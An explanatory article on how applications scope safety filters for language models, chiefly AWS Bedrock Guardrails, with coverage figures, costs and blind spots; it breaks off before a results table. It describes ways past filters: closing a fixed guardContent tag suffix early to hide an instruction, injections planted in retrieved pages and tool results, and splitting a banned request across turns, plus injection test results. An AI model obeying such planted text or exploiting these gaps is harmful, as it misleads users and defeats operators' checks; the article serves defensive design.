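# Letting the caller decide which parts of a conversation a safety filter inspects

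## What a safety filter reads and who sets its scope

A safety filter for a language model is a classifier or set of rules, separate from the model, that checks the model's input and output text against a policy. Vendors usually sell it as a "guardrail". Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies one with Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can set it to look for hateful or violent content, topics they have banned, particular words, personal data, or answers that the source material does not support. When a filter finds a violation, it may block the message, mask a few words, or only report the finding and leave the decision to the application.

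A safety filter's *scope* is the set of text spans and fields in a request or response that it reads. Several products let the application choose the scope for each request. A narrow scope saves money and avoids some false alarms, but the model still receives the text outside it.

### The parts of a request and their authors

When a person types a line to a chatbot, the application sends the model more than that line, usually the whole conversation so far along with instructions and reference material. A travel assistant that can search for flights and look up hotels might send all of the following.

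| Part of the request | Who writes it | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, as standing instructions | "Help customers plan trips; quote prices in euros" |
| Earlier turns | The end user and the model, as the application stored them | Questions about Lisbon, with the replies |
| New user message | The end user | "Find me a quiet hotel near the station" |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever wrote each document; the application picks them | The agency's refund rules, a hotel's own web page |
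| Tool definitions | The developer, or the maker of the tool | A description of the flight search and its inputs |
| Tool calls | The model | A search for flights on 3 May |
| Tool results | An outside program, often passing on other people's text | A list of fares, guests' reviews |

A tool is a program that the model can ask the application to run. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, describes how this works (OpenAI, 2025). The developer's message lists the available tools. The model writes a message to one of them, the tool's response becomes a new message in the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This cycle repeats until the model has finished. One question from an end user can therefore lead to a series of requests in which most of the new text comes from programs.

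The application gives each message a role that names its source. OpenAI's roles do not exactly match those in the table. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the developer's instructions "developer" messages. Retrieved documents have no role of their own, and the "user" role also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers may also send "assistant" messages that the model did not write. A filter that relies on roles therefore depends on the application labeling the source of each message correctly.

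Several parties can affect what a safety filter reads. The *end user* types the messages. The *caller* is the application, or its developer, that assembles the request and sends it. In a large organisation, an *administrator* sets policy for all callers. AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* defines a setting that lets a Bedrock administrator decide whether a compulsory filter must follow the callers' choices. Some administrators work through an AI gateway, which is software between applications and models that routes requests and can apply filters. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway setting that sends the filter either the user's text alone or the full exchange. The *provider* runs the model or the filter as a service and decides which fields the filter can read.

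The fifth party is the *outside author*, who wrote the hotel page or guest review that the application fetched and has no account with any of the other parties. The outside author is nearly always harmless, but the fetched text may contain a *prompt injection*, which is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its developer or user did not give. An injection is direct when the end user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document or a tool result. According to SC Media, in many cases a person looking at the material would not see the malicious text, though it still affects the model's response.

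OpenAI trains its models to give no authority to instructions in tool results or quoted text. This defence is inside the model and can fail. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This risk explains the interest in a second, independent check on the text.

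### Two readers, and the gap between them

The second check is independent in an awkward way too, because the filter and the model read separately. When a Bedrock filter runs as part of a model call, the service first passes it the text in scope. If the filter finds nothing to block, the model then receives the request, including the parts that the filter skipped. The model can act on a sentence that the filter never saw. A *blind spot* is text of this kind, which the model receives and the filter does not read. *Coverage* measures how much of the request lies outside it:

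coverage = characters the filter read ÷ characters the model received

AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives an example using Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations. A developer has banned the topic of heavy metal music. The caller sends the instruction "Only answer with a list of songs", which is unmarked, and a request for a playlist of heavy metal songs, which is marked for checking. The filter blocks the message after checking only the marked request, which is 39 of the 72 characters (54 per cent). Had the caller marked the instruction instead, the filter would have checked the other 33 characters (46 per cent), found nothing harmful, and let the request for heavy metal through to the model. The filter could then have caught the banned topic only when checking the model's reply.

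Coverage measures the share of characters the filter reads, but risk is not spread evenly across characters. The 33 unread characters in Amazon's example are the developer's own words, so leaving them out does no harm. But a 20,000-character request with 99 per cent coverage has 200 unread characters, enough for an instruction to email a customer's bookings to a stranger. The total must also include everything the model received, including tool results, or the figure will overstate how much the filter read. AWS keeps a similar count for images, and its *GuardrailImageCoverage* defines the total as every image in the request, guarded or not.

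A blind spot is text that the filter never reads. In an ordinary missed detection, the filter reads a harmful passage and scores it as harmless. A better classifier or a stricter threshold can address missed detections, but neither helps with blind spots. Microsoft gives an example from Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The filter on an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) flags even low-severity violence in the user's messages and the final output, but it has no control for violence on tool calls or tool responses. Violent text in a tool's reply therefore passes unread, however strict the threshold. From the outside, the two failures look alike because the filter raises no alarm in either case.

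### Three ways of setting scope

In the first arrangement, the caller sends one request and marks the passages the filter should check. Bedrock works this way when the caller wraps text in special tags or blocks. The filter then checks only the marked text, while the model receives the whole request.

In the second, the caller sends text it chooses to a separate checking service and deals with the model on its own. AWS's *Concepts* describes one such service, InvokeGuardrailChecks. It runs only the checks the caller names, on only the messages the caller submits, so each step of an agent's work can have a different combination. It accepts three roles (system, user and assistant), so a caller who wants a tool result checked has to submit it under one of them. The service returns scores and blocks nothing. Similarly, when an application calls Google Cloud's Model Armor filter directly, the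 filter reports possible violations and the application decides what to do about them. The caller therefore controls both what the filter reads and what happens after a finding. The service cannot calculate coverage either, because it never receives the request that went to the model.

In the third approach, the product fixes which fields the filter reads, which removes at least part of the caller's choice. According to AWS, a filter attached to a Converse request does not evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments of tool calls. Foundry can check user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, but it checks tool calls and tool responses only for agents, not for plain model deployments. Where text appears in a workflow can matter as much as which field it is in. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only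 for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the function tools to which the developer has attached them. An agent in the middle of the chain may therefore handle a lot of text that neither the input check nor the output check reads.

One product can combine these arrangements. Converse lets the caller mark text within messages for inspection, but the provider excludes the tool fields, so some content can go uninspected even when a developer marks text carefully.

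### When the caller marks nothing

Any system of marks needs a rule for requests that contain none. This *no-mark default* is either to read everything or to read nothing. In Converse, the filter reads the messages in full if they carry no marks, but it skips a system prompt that carries none. In Bedrock's older interface, callers write tags into the prompt, and the default depends on the filter. The prompt-attack filter requires tags, while the other filters read an untagged prompt in full, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. If a developer forgets the tags, Bedrock still checks the prompt for hate speech but not for injections.

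If a developer forgets to mark which text the filter should read, the default determines how easy the mistake is to notice. Under "read everything", the developer pays for the filter to process long documents and old turns, waits longer for answers, and may find the filter blocking the application's own instructions. Somebody is likely to notice because these problems are annoying. Under "read nothing", the application runs fast and cheaply, and the filter's log is empty. The log would look the same if the filter were reading everything and users were well behaved, so somebody has to check how much text the filter covers to find the mistake.

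The filter reads everything by default, but only while no block is marked. AWS warns that a single marked block anywhere in the messages makes the filter skip every unmarked block. Suppose a developer whose application uses the default marks an uploaded file, intending to add a check on it. The filter was already reading the file, so the mark's only effect is to stop it from reading the rest of the conversation.

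### Why callers narrow the scope, and the objection

Callers have good reasons to leave text out, most obviously cost. AWS recommends checking a shorter section of the input because it is cheaper and performs better, and suggests that the system prompt, search results from trusted sources and conversation history may not need checking.

In the same agent toolkit, OpenAI runs input checks in parallel with the model by default so that the end user waits less. The model may therefore already have run a tool by the time a check flags the input.

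Avoiding false alarms is perhaps the strongest reason to let the caller exclude the developer's instructions from inspection. A system prompt and an attempt to override it both tell a model how to behave. AWS acknowledges the resemblance and tells developers to tag the user's input so that its prompt-attack filter doesn't inspect the system prompt.

Limiting what a filter reads can also protect privacy, because a filter that looks for personal data creates records of what it finds. Bedrock's trace, the detailed log of a check, contains the original names and email addresses even when the filter has masked them in the reply, and AWS tells customers to treat it as sensitive. Text the filter does not read adds no matches to that log.

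The basic objection is that narrowing the scope saves most on the longest parts of a request, and outsiders can often write those parts, such as documents and tool results. A caller who leaves them out is relying on facts that can change. A document collection deserves trust only while strangers cannot add to it. Conversation history has "already been evaluated" only if the filter's scope included it at the time, and a tool result that the filter skipped on the first turn is still unchecked on the tenth. Invicti, a security vendor, points out that an injection in a document store affects every later session that draws on it. OWASP's 2026 text, which Invicti quotes, locates the exposure "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

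It is less certain how much harm this does in practice. OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP conceded it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. The objection rests on who can write into the unread text, so it does not depend on a long record of losses.

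## How callers mark text for checking in Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock has two main interfaces for running a model, and callers mark text differently in each. InvokeModel, the older one, takes requests in the chosen model's format, and the caller writes tags into the prompt. Converse uses the same message format for every model, and the caller puts the text to be checked in a special block. With either interface, the caller first names a *guardrail*, Bedrock's term for a stored filter configuration with an ID and a version number.

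Callers can mark text only from code, not in the Bedrock console, the website where developers build guardrails and test prompts on them. Tests in the console therefore check the whole prompt, and a guardrail that does well in them may behave differently when the application sends marked prompts.

### Tags in an InvokeModel prompt

To use tags, the caller chooses a short suffix and puts it in the request's `tagSuffix` field. The tag's name is Bedrock's reserved prefix, `amazon-bedrock-guardrails-guardContent`, followed by an underscore and the suffix. The caller writes an opening tag before each passage that the guardrail should read and a closing tag after it, as in HTML.

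In an example from AWS, the prompt for a cloud-support assistant starts with "You are a helpful assistant" and two facts about the customer's account, such as the number of files in storage. Two questions from the customer follow, each between a pair of tags. The guardrail checks the two questions, and the model receives the whole prompt. Each tag's suffix must consist of 1 to 20 letters and digits. The caller can use the tag any number of times in one prompt but cannot nest tagged passages.

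The suffix is meant to stop a simple attack. Suppose the travel assistant always uses the suffix "xyz", and an end user finds this out. The user types a harmless question, then the closing tag, then an instruction to ignore the agency's refund rules. The application wraps the whole message in tags, but the marked passage ends at the user's closing tag. The guardrail therefore checks only the question, while the model receives both the question and the instruction. The application's own closing tag is left unmatched, but an attacker could match it by typing another opening tag.

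AWS therefore recommends a new random suffix for every request. A suffix that never changes, however long, gives no protection once somebody has read the code. Longer suffixes are also harder to guess. If upper and lower case count as different, a 20-character suffix has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. Bedrock also accepts a one-character suffix, which has only 62, so an attacker could paste all 62 closing tags into a single message.

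Amazon's own samples do not always follow this advice. AWS's *Inference using Chat Completions API* explains how to attach a guardrail to requests written in OpenAI's message format. Its Python and Java samples both fix the suffix as "xyz", and neither tags any text. It is also unclear how tags work with this API, because AWS says elsewhere that they apply only to InvokeModel and its streaming version.

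### What happens to an untagged prompt

If an InvokeModel prompt has no tags, the prompt-attack filter does not check it, but the other filters check all of it. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the prompt-attack filter looks for prompt injections, attempts to extract the system prompt, and jailbreaks, which try to get past the model's safety training.

This exception exists because an InvokeModel prompt can be a single string in which the developer's instructions run straight into the user's words. In AWS's example, a bank's instructions begin by telling the model that it is a banking assistant. An attacker's message begins by telling the model that it is a chemistry expert, then asks how to make sulfuric acid. Without tags, the filter would have to guess which passage came from the developer. A wrong guess would block every request the bank's application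 sends, so Amazon chose to switch the filter off for untagged prompts.

A developer could easily miss this. AWS's *Test your guardrail* lists three mistakes that make an InvokeModel request fail, including turning on a guardrail without adding its configuration field to the request, but leaving out the tags is not one of them. A caller who includes the field but forgets the tags gets an ordinary answer from the model, and a quick test with an offensive message would suggest that everything works.

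A tag does not name a particular filter, so the same tags set the scope for all of them. Once the caller tags the user's question to switch on the prompt-attack filter, the hate-speech and personal-data filters stop checking the rest of the prompt. A developer who relied on the default to check retrieved documents for personal data now has to tag those documents too. The developer's own instructions are harder to handle, because tagging them for a personal-data check also exposes them to the prompt-attack filter and its false alarms. To run one check without the other, the caller needs a second guardrail and a separate call.

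### Blocks in a Converse request

A Converse request contains a list of messages, each with a list of content blocks. Ordinary text goes in a text block. To mark a passage for checking, the caller puts it in a `guardContent` block instead, and the model still receives the passage as part of the message. The block can hold only text or an image, according to AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock*.

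This design needs no suffix. The structure of the request marks where the block ends, so an end user cannot end it early by typing something into it, provided that the application builds its requests with an ordinary software library. Converse also keeps the system prompt in a separate field from the messages. That is probably why the prompt-attack filter can work on unmarked Converse messages, since the request already identifies which words are the developer's.

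AWS lists four combinations because the messages and the system prompt have different defaults. The table shows all four, with character counts from an example that joins two of Amazon's own. The system prompt is "Only respond with Welsh heavy metal songs." (42 characters). The user's message consists of the instruction "Only answer with a list of songs." (33) and the request "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." (39). Where the messages contain marked text, only the playlist request is marked.

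| | System prompt marked | System prompt not marked |
|---|---|---|
| **Some message text marked** | Reads the marked text in both: 81 of 114 characters (71%) | Reads the marked message text only: 39 of 114 (34%) |
| **No message text marked** | Reads the marked system prompt and all message text: 114 of 114 (100%) | Reads all message text: 72 of 114 (63%) |

Marking the system prompt adds to the text the guardrail checks, but marking part of the messages excludes the rest of them. Each effect holds whether or not the caller also marks the other. An administrator can prevent accidental narrowing with a compulsory guardrail in comprehensive mode, which checks all text regardless of marks. AWS provides this setting separately for messages and system prompts.

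Because the guardrail checks every message by default, one blocked question can cause it to block acceptable requests later in the conversation. *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, an AWS blog post reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a chatbot whose guardrail bans the topic of bananas. A customer asks whether the shop sells bananas, and the guardrail blocks the question. The customer then asks to book a flight. The application resends the whole conversation, including the banana question, so the guardrail blocks the flight request and will keep blocking whatever the customer asks next.

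The post's remedy is to mark only the latest user message or the last few turns, which also avoids paying to check the same text again on every turn. The post acknowledges that some attacks spread over several turns, and advises developers to start with one turn and adjust as needed. That advice is reasonable for a harmless topic such as bananas, but if an attack builds up slowly, the developer would need some way to notice that one turn is too few, and a guardrail that checks only one turn doesn't provide that.

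Many developers never write the marks themselves. According to HKU SPACE, the Bedrock integrations in three popular tools (LiteLLM, LangChain AWS and Strands Agents) either check only the last turn by default or offer a setting that does so. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig* describes one such setting, which is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the library wraps the text and images of the latest user message in `guardContent` blocks, so the guardrail no longer checks the rest of the conversation. The setting is described as a way to save time and money.

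### What the coverage trace reports

Bedrock reports how much text the guardrail checked if the caller requests a trace. In Converse, the caller sets the trace to "enabled" in the guardrail's configuration, and in InvokeModel, the caller sends a header. AWS publishes the trace for the playlist message, sent without a system prompt. It lists the banned topic and includes an entry called `guardrailCoverage` with the counts that give the 54 per cent, 39 characters guarded out of 72. The model used no tokens (the units of text that models process) because the guardrail stopped the message before the model ran.

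The trace gives the two counts and the violations found, but it does not identify the skipped sentence, "Only answer with a list of songs." Finding out which text was not checked means searching the original request for what the caller left unmarked. This takes seconds with two sentences but much longer with a forty-message conversation, and it is impossible if the organisation didn't keep the request.

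A low percentage of checked text is a reason to look at the request, but it does not by itself show that anything dangerous got through. In the streaming version of Amazon's sample playlist program, one message contains the same sentence twice, once in a plain text block and once in a `guardContent` block. By the same count, the guardrail would check 39 of 78 characters, or 50 per cent, although the unchecked half is an exact copy of the checked half.

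The playlist example involves no tools, so it does not show whether the total, 72 in that case, would also count the characters in a tool result. If Bedrock leaves tool results out of the total as well as the check, it could report 100 per cent coverage for an agent whose model reads thousands of unchecked characters. A developer could test this by adding a tool result of known length and seeing whether the total changes.

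Without a trace, an InvokeModel response gives the guardrail's result only as "INTERVENED" or "NONE", according to AWS. "NONE" may mean that the guardrail checked the whole prompt and found no problem, or that it checked only one tagged sentence out of fifty.

### Fields that marks cannot reach

Marks affect only ordinary text and images. A guardrail specified in a Converse request skips tool results, tool definitions and tool call arguments, and AWS states that this applies to every type of filter.

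In the travel assistant, this can leave much of the exchange unchecked. An end user asks for a quiet hotel near the station, and the guardrail checks the question. The model responds with a call to the hotel search, and the guardrail skips the arguments, even if the model has copied the customer's passport number into them. The application runs the search and returns a page of guests' reviews as a tool result. The guardrail skips the reviews too, although outside authors wrote them. Finally, the model writes a recommendation, which the guardrail checks.

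Repeated tool use makes the imbalance worse. Each tool result leads to a new Converse request containing the conversation so far. The Strands setting described above selects the last user message that contains text or an image, so it still selects the user's question when tool results follow it. If the model makes ten searches one after another, the application sends eleven requests, and the guardrail checks the same question in each one without ever checking the search results.

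The caller cannot fix this by marking the tool result, because a tool result has its own type of block, which a `guardContent` block cannot contain. The caller could copy the result's text into a separate `guardContent` block. But the guardrail would then skip all unmarked message text, including the user's question, so the caller would have to mark the question as well.

Many models produce reasoning before they answer, and Bedrock returns it in separate reasoning blocks. AWS's guardrails don't check these blocks either. This matters little if the application discards the reasoning, but an application that displays it is showing end users unchecked text.

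### The word filter and the grounding blocks

An example in Amazon's guide to Converse appears to contradict the rule that a single `guardContent` block excludes all unmarked message text from checking. The example has a marked reference text about the capitals of the UK and Japan, an unmarked sentence ("Some additional background information."), and a marked question about Japan's capital. The guardrail has a word filter that blocks "background". Under the rule, the filter should skip the unmarked sentence, but AWS says the filter checks it anyway, and explains only that the behaviour depends on which filters the guardrail uses.

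Bedrock's contextual grounding check tests whether the model's answer agrees with a reference text and addresses the user's question. To run it, the caller labels the block containing the reference text `grounding_source` and the block containing the question `query`. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, blocks with only these labels go to the grounding check and no other filter. To send a block to the other filters, the caller must add the label `guard_content` or leave the block unlabeled.

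The word filter therefore treats neither marked block in the example as a mark, so it falls back to reading all of the messages except those two blocks, which are reserved for the grounding check. If this is right, the passage is correct and the general warning about `guardContent` blocks is too broad. Some doubt remains because AWS documents the fallback for the equivalent InvokeModel tags but not for Converse. However, the "background" example fits it exactly, and a developer can confirm it by sending that request.

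On this reading, if a developer adds a grounding check to catch false answers and labels the end user's question only as `query`, the filters for hate speech, banned topics, personal data and prompt attacks don't check the question. They also skip the reference text, which can run to 100,000 characters, if it has only its grounding label. The developer can fix this by adding `guard_content` to both labels, but this counts as marking text for those filters, so they then skip any message text left unmarked.

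Two smaller contradictions concern InvokeModel. AWS says that callers may not nest tags, but for the grounding check it tells them to put a reference text's tag inside a `guardContent` tag if they want the other filters to check that text. The ban presumably covers only tags of the same kind. AWS also says that a guardrail checks the "complete prompt" when there are no tags, but that it does not check system prompts by default. Both statements could be true if they describe different model formats, since a guardrail can skip a system prompt only when the request keeps it separate from the rest of the prompt. AWS does not explain when each statement applies, so a developer who depends on either should test it with the model in question.

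### Sending text for a separate check

A caller can avoid marking text by sending it to one of Bedrock's two checking services. One of them, ApplyGuardrail, runs a stored guardrail on any text the caller submits, without running a model, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes. The caller labels the text as input or output, and the guardrail applies its rules for prompts or responses accordingly. An application can check a user's question before searching for documents and skip the search if the question breaks the rules.

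The response includes a coverage count, but its total can reflect only what the caller submitted, unlike the total in a Converse trace. If a caller retrieves five documents and submits only one for checking, the response could show full coverage even though the other four reach the model unchecked.

Amazon suggests using ApplyGuardrail to check tool traffic. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* provides code that calls it before the agent starts work, before each tool runs, and after each tool returns its result. If the check before a tool call finds a violation, the code cancels the call. If the check after the call finds one, the code replaces the result with a short notice, so the model never receives the original.

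This closes much of the gap, but the code checks less than the accompanying description suggests. The first check is supposed to cover user input, data from other agents and retrieved documents, but it reads only the text of the most recent user message. The second check reads only tool arguments that are plain strings, so a list of email addresses or a nested record goes through unchecked. A developer can also limit the tool checks to tools named in a list. That makes sense when a web search needs stricter rules than a customer database, but any tool added later goes unchecked unless someone adds it to the list.

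The sample code submits tool results as output, but AWS's example of setting up the prompt-attack filter through code covers only input. If the filter skips text labelled as output, the sample checks a fetched web page for hate speech and personal data but not for injections, which are the main reason to distrust the page. Amazon's console instructions mention separate levels for prompts and responses, so the documentation doesn't settle whether the filter skips output. A cautious caller would submit tool results as input, or submit them once as input and once as output.

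The newer service, InvokeGuardrailChecks, gives the caller even more freedom. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced it in June. An agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, and Amazon argues that a single guardrail doesn't work well for all of them because their risks differ. InvokeGuardrailChecks needs no stored guardrail, and the caller can choose individual checks, such as jailbreak detection without injection detection. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests calling it before the model runs, before a tool runs, after a tool returns, or anywhere else in the application.

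It offers fewer kinds of check than a stored guardrail. Callers can check for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, but not for banned topics or listed words, so it could not enforce the ban on heavy metal. AWS's *Using the API* shows a response format that gives the number of text units each check processed, which Amazon uses for billing, instead of coverage.

ApplyGuardrail and InvokeGuardrailChecks also divide responsibility differently. With ApplyGuardrail, a security team can write the rules once and store them, and callers choose only what text to submit. With InvokeGuardrailChecks, the caller chooses the text, the checks, the score that counts as a violation and the response to it. An administrator has little control over these choices. AWS's *Set up permissions* explains that there is no stored guardrail for a permission to refer to. An organisation can restrict who may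 call the service, such as by network address, but Amazon describes no permission that would make a caller run a particular check or submit particular text.

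## A support assistant whose documents go unchecked

When a caller follows Amazon's suggestions, a filter may read only a small part of a request. In an invented example, a company that sells household cleaning products runs a support assistant on Bedrock. A customer types a 200-character question. The application sends the model that question along with a 1,500-character system prompt, 9,000 characters of help pages found by its search, and 4,000 characters of earlier conversation. The request totals 14,700 characters.

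If the developer marks only the question, the guardrail inspects 1.4 per cent of the request. Marking the help pages as well raises that share to 63 per cent.

### What wider checking costs

AWS bills guardrails by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters, and charges the full price for a partly filled unit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists content filters, which include the check for prompt attacks, at $0.15 per 1,000 units. Checking for banned topics costs another $0.15, and checking for personal data another $0.10. The table shows the cost of checking a million requests like this one.

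| Text the caller marks | Coverage | Text units per request | Content filters only | With banned topics and personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.4% | 1 | $150 | $400 |
| Question and help pages | 63% | 10 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Nothing (Converse reads all but the system prompt) | 90% | 14 | $2,100 | $5,600 |
| Everything | 100% | 15 | $2,250 | $6,000 |

These totals assume that AWS adds the passages together before rounding up. Checking the model's reply costs extra, but the amount is the same in every row.

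Whether $2,250 is a lot depends on the model. At roughly four characters to a token, the request contains about 3,700 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices one of the strongest current models at $8 per million input tokens. A million requests would cost about $29,000 for input alone, and full checking with content filters would add 8 per cent to that. With DeepSeek v3.2, which Bedrock sells at $0.62 per million input tokens, the input would cost about $2,300, so full checking would double the input bill. With Gemma 4 E2B, a small model priced at $0.04 per million input tokens, the filter would cost fifteen times as much as the input.

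Cost is therefore a serious reason to narrow the scope for a company that runs a small model at high volume, but a weak one for a company that pays for a frontier model. It was a better reason before AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 per cent cut in the price of content filters. At the old price, checking everything instead of the question alone would have added $10,500 per million requests, compared with $2,100 now. Customers of Amazon's separate European Sovereign Cloud still pay more. Full checking there comes to about €3,900 at the rates in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

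A developer who worries mainly about injections can also check the help pages for only those. InvokeGuardrailChecks, the service that lets callers pick individual checks, charges $0.08 per 1,000 units to check for prompt attacks. Sending the help pages to that service and marking only the question in the model call would cost $870 per million requests, compared with $1,500 for marking both.

### "The developer wrote the system prompt"

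Amazon also argues that some text needs no check, partly because developers write system prompts themselves. This holds for the cleaning company as long as the 1,500 characters are fixed text that a developer has read. In that case, leaving them out of the check loses nothing and avoids the false alarms that instructions tend to set off.

The reason for skipping the system prompt no longer holds when the prompt becomes a template. Suppose a developer wants friendlier replies and inserts the customer's name, company and delivery note into the system prompt. Customers type all of these into their own profiles, so they now write part of the text that the guardrail skips. The model also treats instructions in the system prompt as the most authoritative.

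AWS's cloud-support example also leaves account facts unmarked. A count of stored files is safe because Amazon's systems produce it. But if a developer changed the example to list file names, anyone who could upload a file could put their own words into the unmarked text.

The fix is simple. In Converse, the caller can mark the inserted fields and leave the developer's sentences unmarked, or move the customer's details into the user message and mark them there. The problem is harder to notice, because changing the wording of a greeting doesn't look like changing a security control.

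### "The search results come from trusted sources"

The help pages make up most of the request, so leaving trusted search results unchecked, as Amazon suggests, saves the most money. This is sound as long as the company's own staff write every page and nobody else can alter one. Accurate pages are not enough, because a model may follow an instruction it finds in a page. The company should therefore let people edit the pages only if it would also let them edit the system prompt.

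Few document collections stay that closed. The company might let customers post tips under each help page, or connect the search to its archive of support emails. AWS sells a managed knowledge base with connectors that copy documents from SharePoint and Confluence, which offices use to share files. The employee who switches on a connector may never have seen the code that selects which text the guardrail checks.

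Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, had a case of this kind in 2026. Its clients can put a form on a public website, and whatever a visitor enters becomes a record in the client's sales database. Researchers at the security company Zenity found that instructions in such an entry could take over a Salesforce AI agent when it later processed the record, making it leak account data such as company names and deal sizes (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The visitor needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything. Zenity reported the problem in June to Salesforce, which had fully fixed it by 18 August.

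This case shows that a stranger's text can reach an agent as a trusted record, but it does not show a scope failure. The attack got past Salesforce's control for stopping data from leaving through links in the agent's output, so the failure at that stage was a missed detection. Poireault does not say whether any filter read the incoming form entries. Salesforce repaired the link control, which does not settle who should check incoming text.

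If the cleaning company leaves its help pages unchecked because of the cost, it can check each page when somebody edits it instead of every time a customer's question retrieves it. If the company has 500 pages of 3,000 characters each, they come to 1,500 text units. At $0.15 per 1,000 units, checking them all costs about 23 cents, and doing so every night costs about $82 a year. This works only for text that the company stores, so an assistant that searches the live web will still retrieve unchecked pages.

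### "The history has already been checked"

AWS gives this reason cautiously, saying that earlier messages "may have already been evaluated". They need no second check if each one passed the guardrail's check when it was new, the application sends it back unchanged, and the rules haven't changed since.

AWS does not store the text that callers send through Converse, so the history in each request is whatever the application supplies. A developer who wants to avoid running a database might keep each conversation in the customer's browser and have the browser return it with every question. The customer can then alter the conversation, including the assistant's replies, before the browser sends it, so the model may receive a different conversation from the one the guardrail checked.

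The guardrail's rules can also change during a conversation. A customer might ask about two products on Monday, the company might ban a related topic on Tuesday, and the customer might reopen the conversation on Wednesday. Monday's messages passed a guardrail that didn't have the ban. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon also periodically updates the models behind the filters, partly to deal with new kinds of attack, and the updates take effect without any action by the company. An old message may therefore have passed a weaker filter than the current one.

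Storing the conversation on the company's servers protects against tampering. To account for changed rules, the company could recheck a conversation whenever a customer reopens it. This would use four text units and cost $0.0006 for content filters. Rechecking on every turn is more expensive because the history keeps growing. If each exchange adds 1,000 characters, the history will be longer than the rest of the request by the twelfth question. Rechecking on every turn also brings back the problem of the shop chatbot that kept refusing a customer because of one old question about bananas.

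### Harmless parts that add up

Even if all three reasons hold, a filter that reads only the question can miss what it means. Suppose the cleaning company bans discussion of mixing its products, because bleach and an acidic limescale remover give off poisonous gas when combined. A customer asks where to use the bleach spray, then where to use the limescale remover, and then, "Can both go in the same bucket?"

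A guardrail that reads only the new question finds no product names and nothing that suggests the banned topic. It correctly passed the two earlier questions, since neither was about mixing. The model receives all three questions, which together contain enough information for it to answer. This customer means no harm, but an attacker can divide a request the same way, across several turns or between a document and a question, so that no part breaks a rule by itself.

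High coverage doesn't guarantee a fix, because coverage measures how many characters the filter checks, regardless of whether it checks them together. The company could send the system prompt, pages, history and question to ApplyGuardrail in four separate calls. Coverage would be 100 per cent, yet no single call would include both the bleach and the bucket. Checking the whole request in one call avoids this, though it may raise more false alarms.

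### How often models follow outsiders' text

A company could accept low coverage if its model reliably ignored instructions in documents. Several recent tests measure how far models do.

A small demonstration by Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools for AI applications, is the closest example to the cleaning company. Arize's *Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Defense* sets up a support assistant with four help articles, two of which contain planted instructions written to look like routine internal notes. One is meant to make the assistant push a $49 protection plan, and the other to make it ask customers for their account email and ZIP code. Arize ran the same questions with no filter, with a filter on the user's message and the reply, and with a filter on the retrieved articles as well. The planted instructions worked every time in the first two set-ups and never in the third.

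The model refused every attack typed by the user, even with no filter, so checking the user's message prevented no successful attacks in this test. The check did stop those attacks before the model ran, which saves money and would matter more with a weaker model. The test used only two planted articles, so the 100 per cent and 0 per cent figures are weak evidence about other assistants. The remedy also had a drawback, because Arize's code discards the whole article when it finds an instruction, and the assistant then has to answer a warranty question without the warranty page.

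OpenAI's figures for its GPT-6 Sol model show the same imbalance at far lower failure rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, or about one failure in 10,000 against one in 35. The two tests may not be equally hard. Still, a developer who marks only the user's question applies the filter to the text where the model seems least likely to fail.

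The broadest comparison uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers 37 scenarios in which an agent could leak data, destroy it or spend money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that attacks on the model had a success rate of 0.1 per cent with a single attempt and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection.

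Even a 0.1 per cent success rate leaves the cleaning company at risk, because the attack has another chance to work each time a customer's question retrieves the planted help page. If each retrieval had an independent 0.1 per cent chance, 10,000 retrievals would produce about ten successes. But they are unlikely to be independent, since the same text will tend to work or fail repeatedly on the same model, so the real number could be zero or several thousand.

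Anthropic also ran tests with and without a check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Of the evidence here, these tests come closest to measuring the effect of scope, because the model and the attacker stay the same and the only change is whether the check reads outsiders' text. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

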